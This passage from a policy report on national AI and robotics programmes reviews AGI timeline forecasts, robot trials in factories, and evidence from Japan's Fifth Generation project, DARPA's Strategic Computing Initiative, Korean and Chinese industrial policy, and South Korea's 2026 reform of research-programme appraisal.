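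Individual experts are usually very unsure of their own forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A ministry that relied only on the panel's best forecaster would still face a wide range of dates.

### How far forecasts moved in 2026

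The AI Futures Project publishes regular updates that show how its forecasts change within a year. In January 2026 its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that the group's timelines had become "a bit longer still". The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April his median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would find harder to give up than all its human programmers, had become more than a year earlier.

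| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their forecast dates had hardly changed but that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. They had previously relied on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest software tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. They acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they added two measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds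 up programmers' work.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds again less than three months later, mostly because of one report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

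They then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave the second half of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle gave late 2027, and extending reports of how much AI speeds up staff gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate.

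The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them use figures from the same company, and some of those figures are employees' opinions of their own productivity. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's figure of 1.7 is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8, which suggests how it separated AI's contribution from the overall speed-up. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising under the August model.

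Forecasters who change their estimates this quickly are hard to judge. They should update when they see strong evidence, and they published their earlier numbers so that anyone could check them. But a government that planned around their January forecast would have had to revise its plan in April and again in November, within one budget year. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause or slow down. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

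Surveys, a slower forecasting method, have also shifted towards earlier dates. The 2023 survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, and its date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates across different methods as meaningful, although they consider any precise date unreliable.

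### The forecasters' record

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, but many forecasters also made short-term predictions. Todd compared these with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, especially superforecasters and the general public. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that it would have worked well to expect their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months.

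Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours, with 80 percent success, by the end of 2026. While the institute was still collecting answers, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

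These errors are a reason to doubt the panel's date of 2050, though they don't prove it wrong. People who underestimate the next eight months of progress may well underestimate the next eight years too, but a system can improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check and still be poor at managing a hospital ward. Forecasters have so far predicted AI's economic effects much better than its test scores. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

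Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median predictions for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This gives their longer-term forecasts some support, though the group was largely made up of junior AI professionals who already shared a view of where the field was going.

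*AI 2027* did worse in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. In November, however, the same group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either progress accelerated sharply in the autumn or METR's estimate is too high. Test results in 2027 should help show which is true.

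### Targets and forecasts for robots

Japan wants about 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, in 18 fields that include restaurants, food manufacturing and medicine, according to The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*. This is a very ambitious target, not a forecast. The IFR's figures imply that Japanese factories have about 440,000 industrial robots in operation. To reach 10 million in 14 years, Japan would have to add more than 700,000 robots a year, even if none wore out. Factories worldwide installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024.

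The target is much more plausible if officials count robots that carry trays around restaurants, which are far cheaper and simpler than factory arms. But meeting it with tray carriers would do less for Japan's supply chain, because they need few of the precise gears and screws that Japanese companies make best.

Exponential growth would make progress toward the target hard to judge. If Japan had 10,000 such robots in 2027 and the number doubled every year, it would pass 10 million in 2037. But in 2032, halfway through, it would have only 320,000, about 3 percent of the goal. Officials could not easily tell at that point whether they were on course unless they also tracked reliability and the amount of work each robot did.

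Ticong (2026) notes in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* that physical AI has already had difficulties in logistics, construction and disaster response, three of the uses Japan most wants it for. The industry ministry has commissioned 380 billion yen of work this fiscal year on a Japanese AI model for robots. It may raise its support to 1 trillion yen over five years if the project makes progress, a condition that gives it a chance to stop if the project does not.

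The IFR is much more cautious. In May 2026 it said that mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers or household robots "will not happen" in the near or medium term. It expects AI to spread widely through traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years. It also reads China's Five-Year Plan as placing the commercialisation of humanoids towards the end of the plan's period, closer to 2030 than to 2026. The federation represents the makers of the machines that humanoids would replace, so it may be inclined to doubt humanoids. But its reasons are sound enough for now. A robot that repeats one movement all day in a factory does not need legs, and a machine with fewer joints is easier to control, faster and more reliable.

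The Japanese and Chinese dates do not really conflict with the federation's, because a company can sell small numbers of humanoids for a few tasks in 2030, long before they are common.

Investors have been bolder. Funding for humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, although the annual *State of AI Report* had predicted that it would dry up as companies struggled to find useful work for the robots. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* acknowledges this increase but maintains that the doubts about deployment may still prove right. Investment reflects investors' hopes, which can last for several years without any robot doing paid work.

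### Trials in factories, laboratories and simulations

The most publicised recent trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google DeepMind announced the results on 10 November 2026 in Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job and another controlled the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96 percent of the time.

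凤凰网, a Chinese news site, adds that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeded in 24 out of 25 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 80 percent to nearly 100, while 2,400 successes out of 2,500 would place the rate almost certainly between 95 and 97 percent. It also matters whether a success meant one bracket or a full container. A robot that places each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

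In the laboratory, Google DeepMind tested the same control model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the results beside those of an earlier model:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

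This is rapid improvement, but a robot that misses the dustpan half the time is not reliable enough for a cleaning job. The range is more informative than the 96 percent from the factory because it shows how sharply performance drops from one seemingly simple task to another.

Other tests use simulated robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is impressive for a model used mainly for text and code. But a simulated robot has no worn gears or greasy sensors, and its falls do no costly damage.

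Factory deployments are more relevant to a ministry, but few companies publish their robots' output. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) describes humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech that worked as a team at a factory of the carmaker Zeekr in March 2025. They lifted boxes, assembled car parts and checked quality, using a model based on DeepSeek's R1. It was the first publicly known deployment of its kind, but without an output figure, the robots can't be compared with the workers beside them. UBTech later showed a humanoid that changes its own batteries, which removes a small but regular need for human help.

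The American company Figure has been more forthcoming. In November 2025 it said that its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about one every 50 seconds, contributing to over 30,000 cars. Figure aimed for shifts without human intervention, but a count of how often someone had to step in would be stronger evidence. The robots also did only one task, which a conventional robot arm might have done faster. They were useful mainly for showing that a humanoid could keep working for months.

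### Why robots may arrive later than software

One reason is the shortage of training data from physical work. Another is that practice takes less time and labor in software. A model can attempt a programming problem a million times overnight and have each answer checked automatically, whereas a robot learning to move boxes handles one at a time, and a person has to put the box back after each attempt.

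Reliability is a harder problem for robots because their mistakes have lasting physical effects. A robot that picks a bracket every 30 seconds makes 960 picks in an eight-hour shift. At a 96 percent success rate it makes about 38 mistakes, and at 99.9 percent it makes about one. At the lower rate, if the robot notices each mistake and calls a worker who needs two minutes to fix it, the worker spends about 77 minutes of the shift on that robot and could look after several more. If the robot doesn't notice a mistake, the wrong bracket may travel down the production line and stop it. A factory manager therefore needs to know both the robot's success rate and how many of its failures it detects.

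The cost of a robot's work depends more on how much human help it needs than on the robot's price. A humanoid that costs €50,000 and works two shifts a day for four years costs about €3 an hour, excluding repairs and electricity. If it needs a quarter of the attention of a technician who costs €40 an hour, that adds €10. If it also works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs €26, which is still less than €40. But if every robot needs its own technician, the factory has bought the robots without saving any money on labour. Cheaper Chinese hardware would therefore save little compared with a model that made fewer mistakes.

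Safety approval adds more time. A chatbot company can release a faulty product to millions of people and correct it the following week, but a robot strong enough to lift a car part can break someone's arm. Factories, insurers and regulators will want evidence from long periods of ordinary work, which will take years to collect. Someone might also talk an AI-controlled robot into doing something dangerous. Google DeepMind released a test of such attempts alongside its new robot model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model. However, Argon is not the model that moved the arms in the Mercedes trial.

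The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first. His example is a self-driving taxi that dropped him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Self-driving cars are a fair comparison for robots because they too have to act safely among people, and they looked nearly ready long before they were common. The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because a robot in a fenced part of a warehouse can stop whenever it meets a situation it can't handle, while stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous.

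### Whether general models will close the gap

The delay may be shorter because robots no longer have to learn everything from robot data. Language models already contain everyday knowledge, such as that mugs have handles and glass breaks, and UBTech and Google DeepMind both use general models to interpret the task and plan the next step. Each improvement in those models improves the robot's planning at almost no extra cost. The result from Artificial Analysis suggests that a general model can also handle some of the control. This progress seems to have shortened forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five, even for definitions that include a robotics test.

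The trials support this argument more strongly for planning than for physical manipulation. A language model can largely reason out which bracket to pick next, but sweeping rubbish into a dustpan depends on small adjustments of force that nobody has written down. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, automated researchers could soon help indirectly by designing better simulations, sensors and training methods for robots. Factories would then have to build the new parts, and the parts would have to pass testing. Widespread robots therefore seem likely to arrive several years after very capable software, although the progress on toolbox lids is a reason not to assume a delay of decades.

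The order in which good control models and good robot bodies arrive also affects which countries gain leverage. If the models come first, robot makers everywhere will want bodies at once, and suppliers of precision screws, reducers and magnets in Japan, Germany and China will have more customers than they can serve. If the bodies come first, the advantage will go to whoever owns a model that can use them, which at present would probably be an American company. South Korea is funding both, so it has some protection against guessing the order wrong, but it has less money for either than a country that funded only the right one.

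## What earlier national technology programmes achieved

From the early 1980s, Japan and the United States each ran a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines without knowing which design would work. These are the closest precedents for a national AGI project. Economists have much better statistics on programmes for steel, ships and advanced manufacturing, but those programmes resemble today's spending on robot parts more than spending on AGI.

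### Japan's Fifth Generation computer

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and, eventually, understand ordinary language. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, quoted its planners' hope that the work would "provide our country with bargaining power", a motive similar to that of governments investing in AI in 2026.

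The project relied on logic programming. A programmer writes down facts, such as "Ken is Taro's father", and rules, such as "a father's father is a grandfather", and the computer works out what follows. Difficult problems need a huge number of these inferences, so the planners wanted special computers that could make many at once. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the research with staff from the computer companies. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. South Korea plans to invest more than eight times as many dollars in its frontier model in 2027 alone, though inflation explains part of the difference.

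ICOT did build its machines. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel credited it with showing that logic could guide the design of hardware and software together, and that parallel computing brought "enormous gains". But the machines never became a successful product. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that general-purpose computers could soon run logic programs well, at a lower price and with far more software to choose from.

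Logic was also the wrong foundation for much of what the planners wanted, so a faster inference machine would not have achieved it. Today's systems translate and hold conversations using neural networks that learn from data, with few rules written by hand.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, respond to the complaint about commercial failure by arguing that the government was funding basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed for industrial competitiveness. This is hard to reconcile with the early hope for bargaining power or the planners' promise of technology "for our own computer industry", and very few programmes would fail if evaluators could choose the goal after seeing the results.

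Japan did get some lasting benefits. The engineers gained experience of parallel computing that they could use at other companies. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven considers the plan itself the most valuable part, because it brought Japan's leading experts together, collected ideas from around the world and passed the results to industry. He also credits the project with changing how European governments organised research, at a time when companies and universities had very little contact even within one country.

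These evaluators knew the project well, which may have made them generous. For example, Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, describes having an "insider's view" after spending a year at the institute on a visitor's grant. A benefit to European research was also an unexpected result for a project meant to strengthen Japan's position. Several foreign governments started rival programmes, including Britain's Alvey Programme and the European Community's ESPRIT, rather than coming to depend on Japanese computers.

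### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA get funding from Congress, much as fear of China has since helped AI companies in Washington. The standard history is Roland and Shiman (2002), *Strategic Computing*. *Computer technology*, a review of that book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists three applications meant to win over the armed services: an AI assistant for Air Force pilots, software to help the Navy direct a battle, and self-driving vehicles for the Army. DARPA also paid for new computer designs and for chips made of gallium arsenide, which can switch faster than silicon.

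According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, DARPA set out to advance a whole field of research at once, from chips to AI software. A robotic vehicle needed software that could interpret camera images, which needed faster computers, which might need better chips. DARPA was therefore less exposed than Japan to the failure of one style of programming, but it needed several advances to be ready at the same time. For example, if four parts each had a 70 percent chance of being ready on time, and their delays were unrelated, the chance that all four would be ready would be 24 percent.

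DARPA spent more than $1 billion before the programme collapsed, having produced working parts, including vehicles that could follow a road slowly, but nothing close to general machine intelligence. Commercial hardware was again part of the problem, because cheap workstations destroyed most of the market for specialised AI computers. Silicon also kept improving, so gallium arsenide never replaced it in general computing.

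Some of the best results came from work that was not central to the plan. In the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which received DARPA money for robotic vehicles, trained a small neural network to steer a van. Neural networks later became the basis of self-driving cars and today's frontier models. A government that pays for many researchers is more likely to fund such work by accident than one that puts all its money into a single design.

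Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead of AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because the web runs on the internet, which grew out of a network that DARPA had paid for earlier. But it is a reminder that funding a programme means giving up whatever the same people and money could have produced elsewhere.

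### South Korea's heavy industry drive

Nobody can say how Japanese or American computing would have developed without these two programmes, because neither had a comparison group. South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive is easier to study because the government supported some manufacturing industries much more than others. From 1973 to 1979 it favoured steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mostly with cheap loans and tax breaks. Interest rates on these loans were about 5 percentage points below ordinary ones.

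*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) uses data from 1967 to 1986 to compare targeted and untargeted industries before, during and after South Korea's industrial drive. The more detailed of its two data sets covers 278 industries, 102 of them targeted. The method assumes that without the drive the two groups would have continued along similar paths. As a check, Lane compares South Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

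South Korea's targeted industries more than doubled their output relative to other industries, and their labour productivity rose by over 15 percent more. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage, which an industry has when it makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of the world's. Some of these gains appeared only in the 1980s, after the government had withdrawn most of the support. Industries that bought a lot from the targeted ones also grew faster, but the drive did little for the targeted industries' suppliers.

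The South Korean government seems to have backed industries that were not already about to succeed. Foreign lenders doubted their prospects at the time, and in 1969 the World Bank helped to block a steel mill because South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The timing of the industrial drive was also political. President Park Chung-hee began it after the United States reduced its military commitment in Asia, because he wanted the materials for an arms industry. It ended when an assassin killed him in 1979.

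Lane's results are strong evidence that the drive built up the industries it targeted, but they do not show that it made South Koreans better off. He did not add up the drive's cost or estimate its effect on the whole economy. He found no sign that it took investment away from other industries, which is encouraging, but the growth in the targeted industries may still have been worth less than the loans and tax breaks that supported it.

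### Share, welfare and leverage in Chinese shipbuilding

A programme can increase a country's market share, welfare or leverage, though politicians often talk as if these were the same. Welfare rises only if the country's people are better off after paying for the programme. A shipyard that sells below cost may win market share while taxpayers lose money, and its government may gain no leverage if customers can buy elsewhere.

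China's shipbuilding programme is a good test because the first two outcomes differed so much. Officials made shipbuilding a strategic industry in 2006 and supported it with cheap land, materials and credit. The subsidies were largely hidden, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) had to infer them in *Industrial Policy Implementation*. They used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate what it cost each yard to build, invest and enter the market. They counted as a subsidy any fall in Chinese costs after the policy began that the yards' other characteristics could not explain. For comparison, they simulated the same world market without the subsidies.

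China's support for its shipbuilding industry came to an estimated 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion. It raised China's share of world shipbuilding from 29 to 42 percent. About 70 percent of the extra production came at the expense of other countries. South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20 percent.

Each 100 yuan of subsidy increased the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders by only 18 yuan. Subsidies also made ships cheaper, but foreign owners bought more than 80 percent of China's output and received most of that benefit. Counting the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return to 24 yuan.

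The design of the policy was partly to blame. More than two-thirds of the money helped new yards to enter the market, and these tended to be small, inefficient and often idle. The government also spent 90 percent of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when workers and materials were expensive. Barwick and colleagues simulated several alternatives:

| Policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
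|---|---|
| All subsidies, as China used them | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies, boom years only | 38 |
| Production and investment subsidies, slump years only | 70 |
| Temporary subsidies for efficient yards only, with steady demand | 75 |

The last policy works best when it runs for three to five years, but even then the shipbuilders gain less than the government spends. A better design could therefore reduce the loss but not turn it into a profit. Officials would also have had trouble finding the efficient yards. China published a list of 60 preferred firms in 2014, and Barwick and colleagues matched 56 of them to their data. Only 31 of those were among the 56 most profitable firms in the model.

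Barwick and colleagues tested several versions of the argument, used to defend such programmes, that market share is worth more than the profits of the firms that hold it. They found no evidence that shipyards learned from one another's experience, and little sign that the subsidies let China take large profits from foreign rivals, because the market was too competitive for anyone to earn them.

Cheaper shipping is a better argument for the subsidies. More ships meant lower freight rates, which increased China's trade by an estimated $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. A country does not gain a full dollar from each extra dollar of trade, but a gain of six or seven cents would roughly cover the part of the subsidies that did not return as profit. Barwick and colleagues did not estimate this gain.

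China may also have gained military strength. Thirteen state-owned yards built both commercial and naval ships, and their deliveries of both rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013. The evidence is thin because data on warships are scarce and the navy might have expanded anyway. Still, a government that expects a long war could reasonably pay for shipyards that lose money in peacetime.

China's extra share of shipbuilding brought much less leverage over its commercial customers. The Japanese and South Korean yards that closed accounted for only 1.6 percent of world production, so shipping companies could still buy from the remaining yards. They could also keep sailing their old ships for years if they lost their supplier of new ones. To gain leverage from market share, a country usually has to drive out its rivals or make something they can't, and China's yards mostly built ordinary ships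 with mature technology.

South Korea's current leverage in memory chips comes partly from an electronics industry that the government promoted during its industrial drive of the 1970s. But Samsung committed itself to memory chips only in 1983, after the drive had ended, and high-bandwidth memory came decades after that. Nobody in 1973 could have counted this leverage among the drive's expected benefits, and nobody has measured how much of it the drive caused.

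### Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 is closer to today's programmes. The Chinese government announced it in 2015 to promote ten industries, including robotics and information technology, and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The government never published a list of the firms it helped, which makes the programme's effects hard to measure.

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, searched the annual reports of listed Chinese manufacturers for mentions of the programme. They treated 718 of 1,657 firms as beneficiaries and compared how the two groups changed between 2011 and 2018. Beneficiaries received about 20 percent more in innovation subsidies, relative to the other firms, and raised their research spending by 0.45 percent of sales, from a typical level of about 4 percent. But they showed no clear improvement in patents, productivity or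 profits.

The margin of error in the productivity result is small enough to make an average gain of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The patent results are weaker evidence, because the beneficiaries' Chinese patents were already growing faster before the programme. The published version of the study, from 2024, has the same main findings. *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, adds that the beneficiaries received no more in total subsidies than other firms. The programme may therefore have relabelled subsidies more than it increased them.

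This result seems at odds with China's obvious progress in electric cars, batteries and robots. One explanation is that the study had little or no data on some of the most important companies. Huawei has never listed its shares, and the battery maker CATL did so only in 2018, the last year of the main sample. Another is that the comparison firms also benefited from other subsidies or better suppliers. If a programme helps both groups equally, this method will find no effect. Chinese industry may also have advanced for reasons that had little to do with the programme.

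*When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different view of the same policy by studying small and medium-sized technology companies on a separate Chinese exchange. Before the programme, companies whose mix of capital and labour suited their region tended to innovate more. A typical increase in this fit was associated with about 9 percent more patent applications. After 2015, that advantage disappeared in the targeted industries, while bank lending to companies in those industries rose. Banks seem to have followed the government's signal and lent to firms less suited to their location. The effect was strong for only two years, so it may reflect a surge in credit more than lasting damage.

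Studies of trade are more favourable. Wu (2025), in *International Spillovers of China's High-Tech Industrial Policies*, used differences in when Beijing added products to its priority lists between 1996 and 2017, and found that the policies significantly increased exports of those products to Germany and the rest of the world. The study covers a longer period and more policies than Made in China 2025. The export gains are compatible with the poor productivity results, because a subsidy can help a firm export more without making it more efficient.

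Made in China 2025 may have done most for China's autonomy. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that Chinese companies have come much closer to the technological frontier but still generally trail foreign ones in global revenue and market share. According to Rhodium Group, China reduced its imports largely by pressing foreign companies to manufacture in China if they wanted to keep selling there. The US or Japanese government would find it harder to cut off a foreign-owned factory in Shanghai than a shipment from abroad, but such a factory does not make other countries dependent on China. Chinese exporters also began using more domestic parts after 2018, which SCCEI's *From Made in China to Made by China* attributes partly to the programme and partly to trade tensions with the United States.

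The programme itself helped cause those tensions. Its early versions included targets for China's share of markets at home and abroad, and the Trump administration cited the programme in 2018 to justify tariffs. Chinese officials then almost stopped mentioning it in public. Branstetter and Li conclude that the benefits were "limited at best" once such harms are taken into account. Governments that now say they want to become indispensable risk creating similar tensions.

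### Known and unknown technologies

South Korea's planners in 1973 could study Japan's steel mills, buy equipment from abroad and compare their steel with a product that customers already wanted. Lane describes Japan's experience as "less a metaphor than a blueprint" for the drive. Chinese shipyards were also catching up with a mature technology. In both cases, the main uncertainty was whether domestic companies could make the product cheaply enough.

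AGI has no such blueprint. Researchers disagree about whether larger language models will be enough, whether a system needs a body and how to recognise success. A ministry could spend its money efficiently on an approach that turns out not to work, as Japan's did in the 1980s with the Fifth Generation project. That project is therefore a better guide to a national AGI institute than steel mills are.

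Japan's Fifth Generation project is an imperfect guide to today's programmes. In 1982 nobody had a system that came close to what the planners wanted, whereas today's models already do a great deal of useful work. Governments also buy much of their computing power from Nvidia, whose processors can run many kinds of model. If the favoured design changes, these processors will probably still be useful, unlike a machine built for logic programming. Governments that fund their own AI chips take more of the risk that their hardware will become obsolete, especially if they design the chips closely around today's models.

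South Korea's frontier model project has similarities to both building a steel mill and the Fifth Generation project. Its developers can learn from existing work, including published research and the open-weight models of Chinese companies. But a model that took two years to match today's best would probably be out of date by the time it was finished, whereas a steel mill that took six years to build could still sell its steel. Lane's finding that benefits can continue long after support ends may therefore apply more to the project's engineers and data centres than to the model itself.

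In physical AI, makers of motors, reducers and precision screws know roughly what they have to produce, and their customers can test whether a part is good enough. Support for these parts resembles the South Korean drive, and officials could copy its practice of helping firms that export successfully. Barwick and colleagues observe that East Asian governments tended to withdraw support from firms that performed badly, while Latin American programmes often had no way to do so. The control models and the best shape for a robot are much less settled, so building a large factory for one kind of humanoid could mean backing the wrong design, as building inference machines did.

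Politics may matter as much as technology. Park ruled as an autocrat facing a military threat from the North, and Lane finds that strategy, not lobbying by heavy industry, determined which sectors received support. Few of today's programmes operate under such conditions. The companies that would build South Korea's data centres and chip plants helped to announce them. Their involvement gives the government useful knowledge but also makes it harder to refuse them money later.

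### The programmes that few people study

These cases are all famous because their results were extreme, which makes them a poor sample of national technology programmes. Suppose 20 governments each run a programme. Two succeed spectacularly, two fail spectacularly, and the other 16 do slightly better or worse than they would have with no programme. A historian who reads only about the four extreme cases will conclude that such programmes have an even chance of transforming a country, when the true figure is one in ten.

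While the Fifth Generation project was attracting attention around the world, Japan's trade ministry was also running Sigma, a project to spread better tools and standards among the country's smaller software companies. Sigma had nothing to do with thinking machines, and few people outside Japan remember it. Yet a present-day scheme that gives small manufacturers vouchers for AI software is much more like Sigma than the Fifth Generation.

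The statistical literature has the same gap. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* describes the evidence on industrial policy as "anecdotal, mixed, and piecemeal", and Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, say systematic study of China's policies is "still in its infancy". Results look less dramatic across a whole sector than in its best-known success. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, reviewed a range of shipbuilding programmes and found mixed results for welfare, and sometimes even for growth.

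Good evidence also takes a long time to produce. Lane's study appeared 52 years after the South Korean drive began, and the shipbuilding study 19 years after China made the industry a priority. Both needed many years of data on what happened after the money was spent. A comparable evaluation of the AI programmes of 2026 may not be available until the 2040s, long after ministers have decided whether to continue them.

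## How ministries appraise the programmes, and how timing changes the result

Governments have to approve these programmes years before anyone can evaluate the results, so their decisions depend heavily on how they appraise proposals. South Korea replaced its review of research programmes in 2026 and exempted many other AI projects from review. These changes save time but don't make it easier to value a programme whose result depends on when a technology arrives.

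### South Korea's review of research programmes

From 2008 until February 2026, South Korean research programmes with a total cost of at least 50 billion won (about $38 million) had to pass a preliminary feasibility study before they could receive money. The Asia Business Daily's *End of PFS, Shift to 'Pre-Inspection'* explains that the government designed the study for large infrastructure projects and applied it to research in the same way. The study took more than two years on average. Planners had to fix the total cost at the start, and any later change needed a separate procedure.

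In January 2025, officials selected the science ministry's AGI research programme for a study, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms Total Budget of 1.445 Trillion Won*. The programme aimed to reach "AGI phase 2" by 2032, but that target means little unless someone defines the phases. The study was a poor way to judge something like AGI. If it had taken the average time, it would have ended in 2027, when the models that existed at its start would have been badly out of date. To calculate an economic return, reviewers would also have had to put a value on a technology that has no agreed definition, and experts' estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades.

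In 2022, Kim reported in *'Preliminary Feasibility Study System' That 'Hinders Nobel Prize' Will Be Overhauled Significantly* that the ministry wanted a higher threshold and shorter studies. The reform that took effect in February 2026 went further and abolished the preliminary feasibility study for research programmes. It distinguishes programmes that mainly do research from those that build something, such as a large laboratory or a space launcher.

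| | Until February 2026 | Research programmes now | Research infrastructure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 billion won | 100 billion won | 100 billion won, at least half of it public |
| Length of review | Over two years on average | About five months | Eight months for the first stage |
| Main criteria | Economic return, technology and policy | Urgency, specificity and duplication | Whether the technology is obtainable and the plan manageable |
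| Total cost | Fixed at the start | An estimate at first | An estimate at first, then fixed in stages |

The review of research programmes runs from November to March, so ministries can revise their plans before they ask for money. Reviewers look at similar programmes together, which should help them spot overlaps and decide which programme needs the money most. The first round could not begin until the law took effect in February 2026, which may be why some reports say the new review takes three months.

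Reviewers assess an infrastructure project before it starts, when the design is complete, and whenever the plan changes substantially, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Removing the Economic Feasibility Yardstick*. A ministry building a complex system first receives money only for design or technology development. The government sets the construction budget once the technology is mature enough.

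"Urgency" is the most worrying of the new criteria for research, because any ministry that wants an AI programme can say, usually correctly, that foreign competitors are moving quickly. But a programme that is urgent, specific and unlike any other can still cost more than it is worth.

### The exemptions of 2025 and 2026

The government could already exempt projects from the old study, and in August 2025 it did so for AI projects in Gyeongnam, Jeonbuk, Gwangju and Daegu. The Gyeongnam project, which applies physical AI to precision manufacturing, was to receive 600 billion won of public money and 400 billion won of private money from 2026 to 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongnam to Become a Hub for Physical AI and SMR Manufacturing*. Gyeongnam was the only one of the four regions that did not have to contribute local money, so it had little reason to ask whether the project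 was good value.

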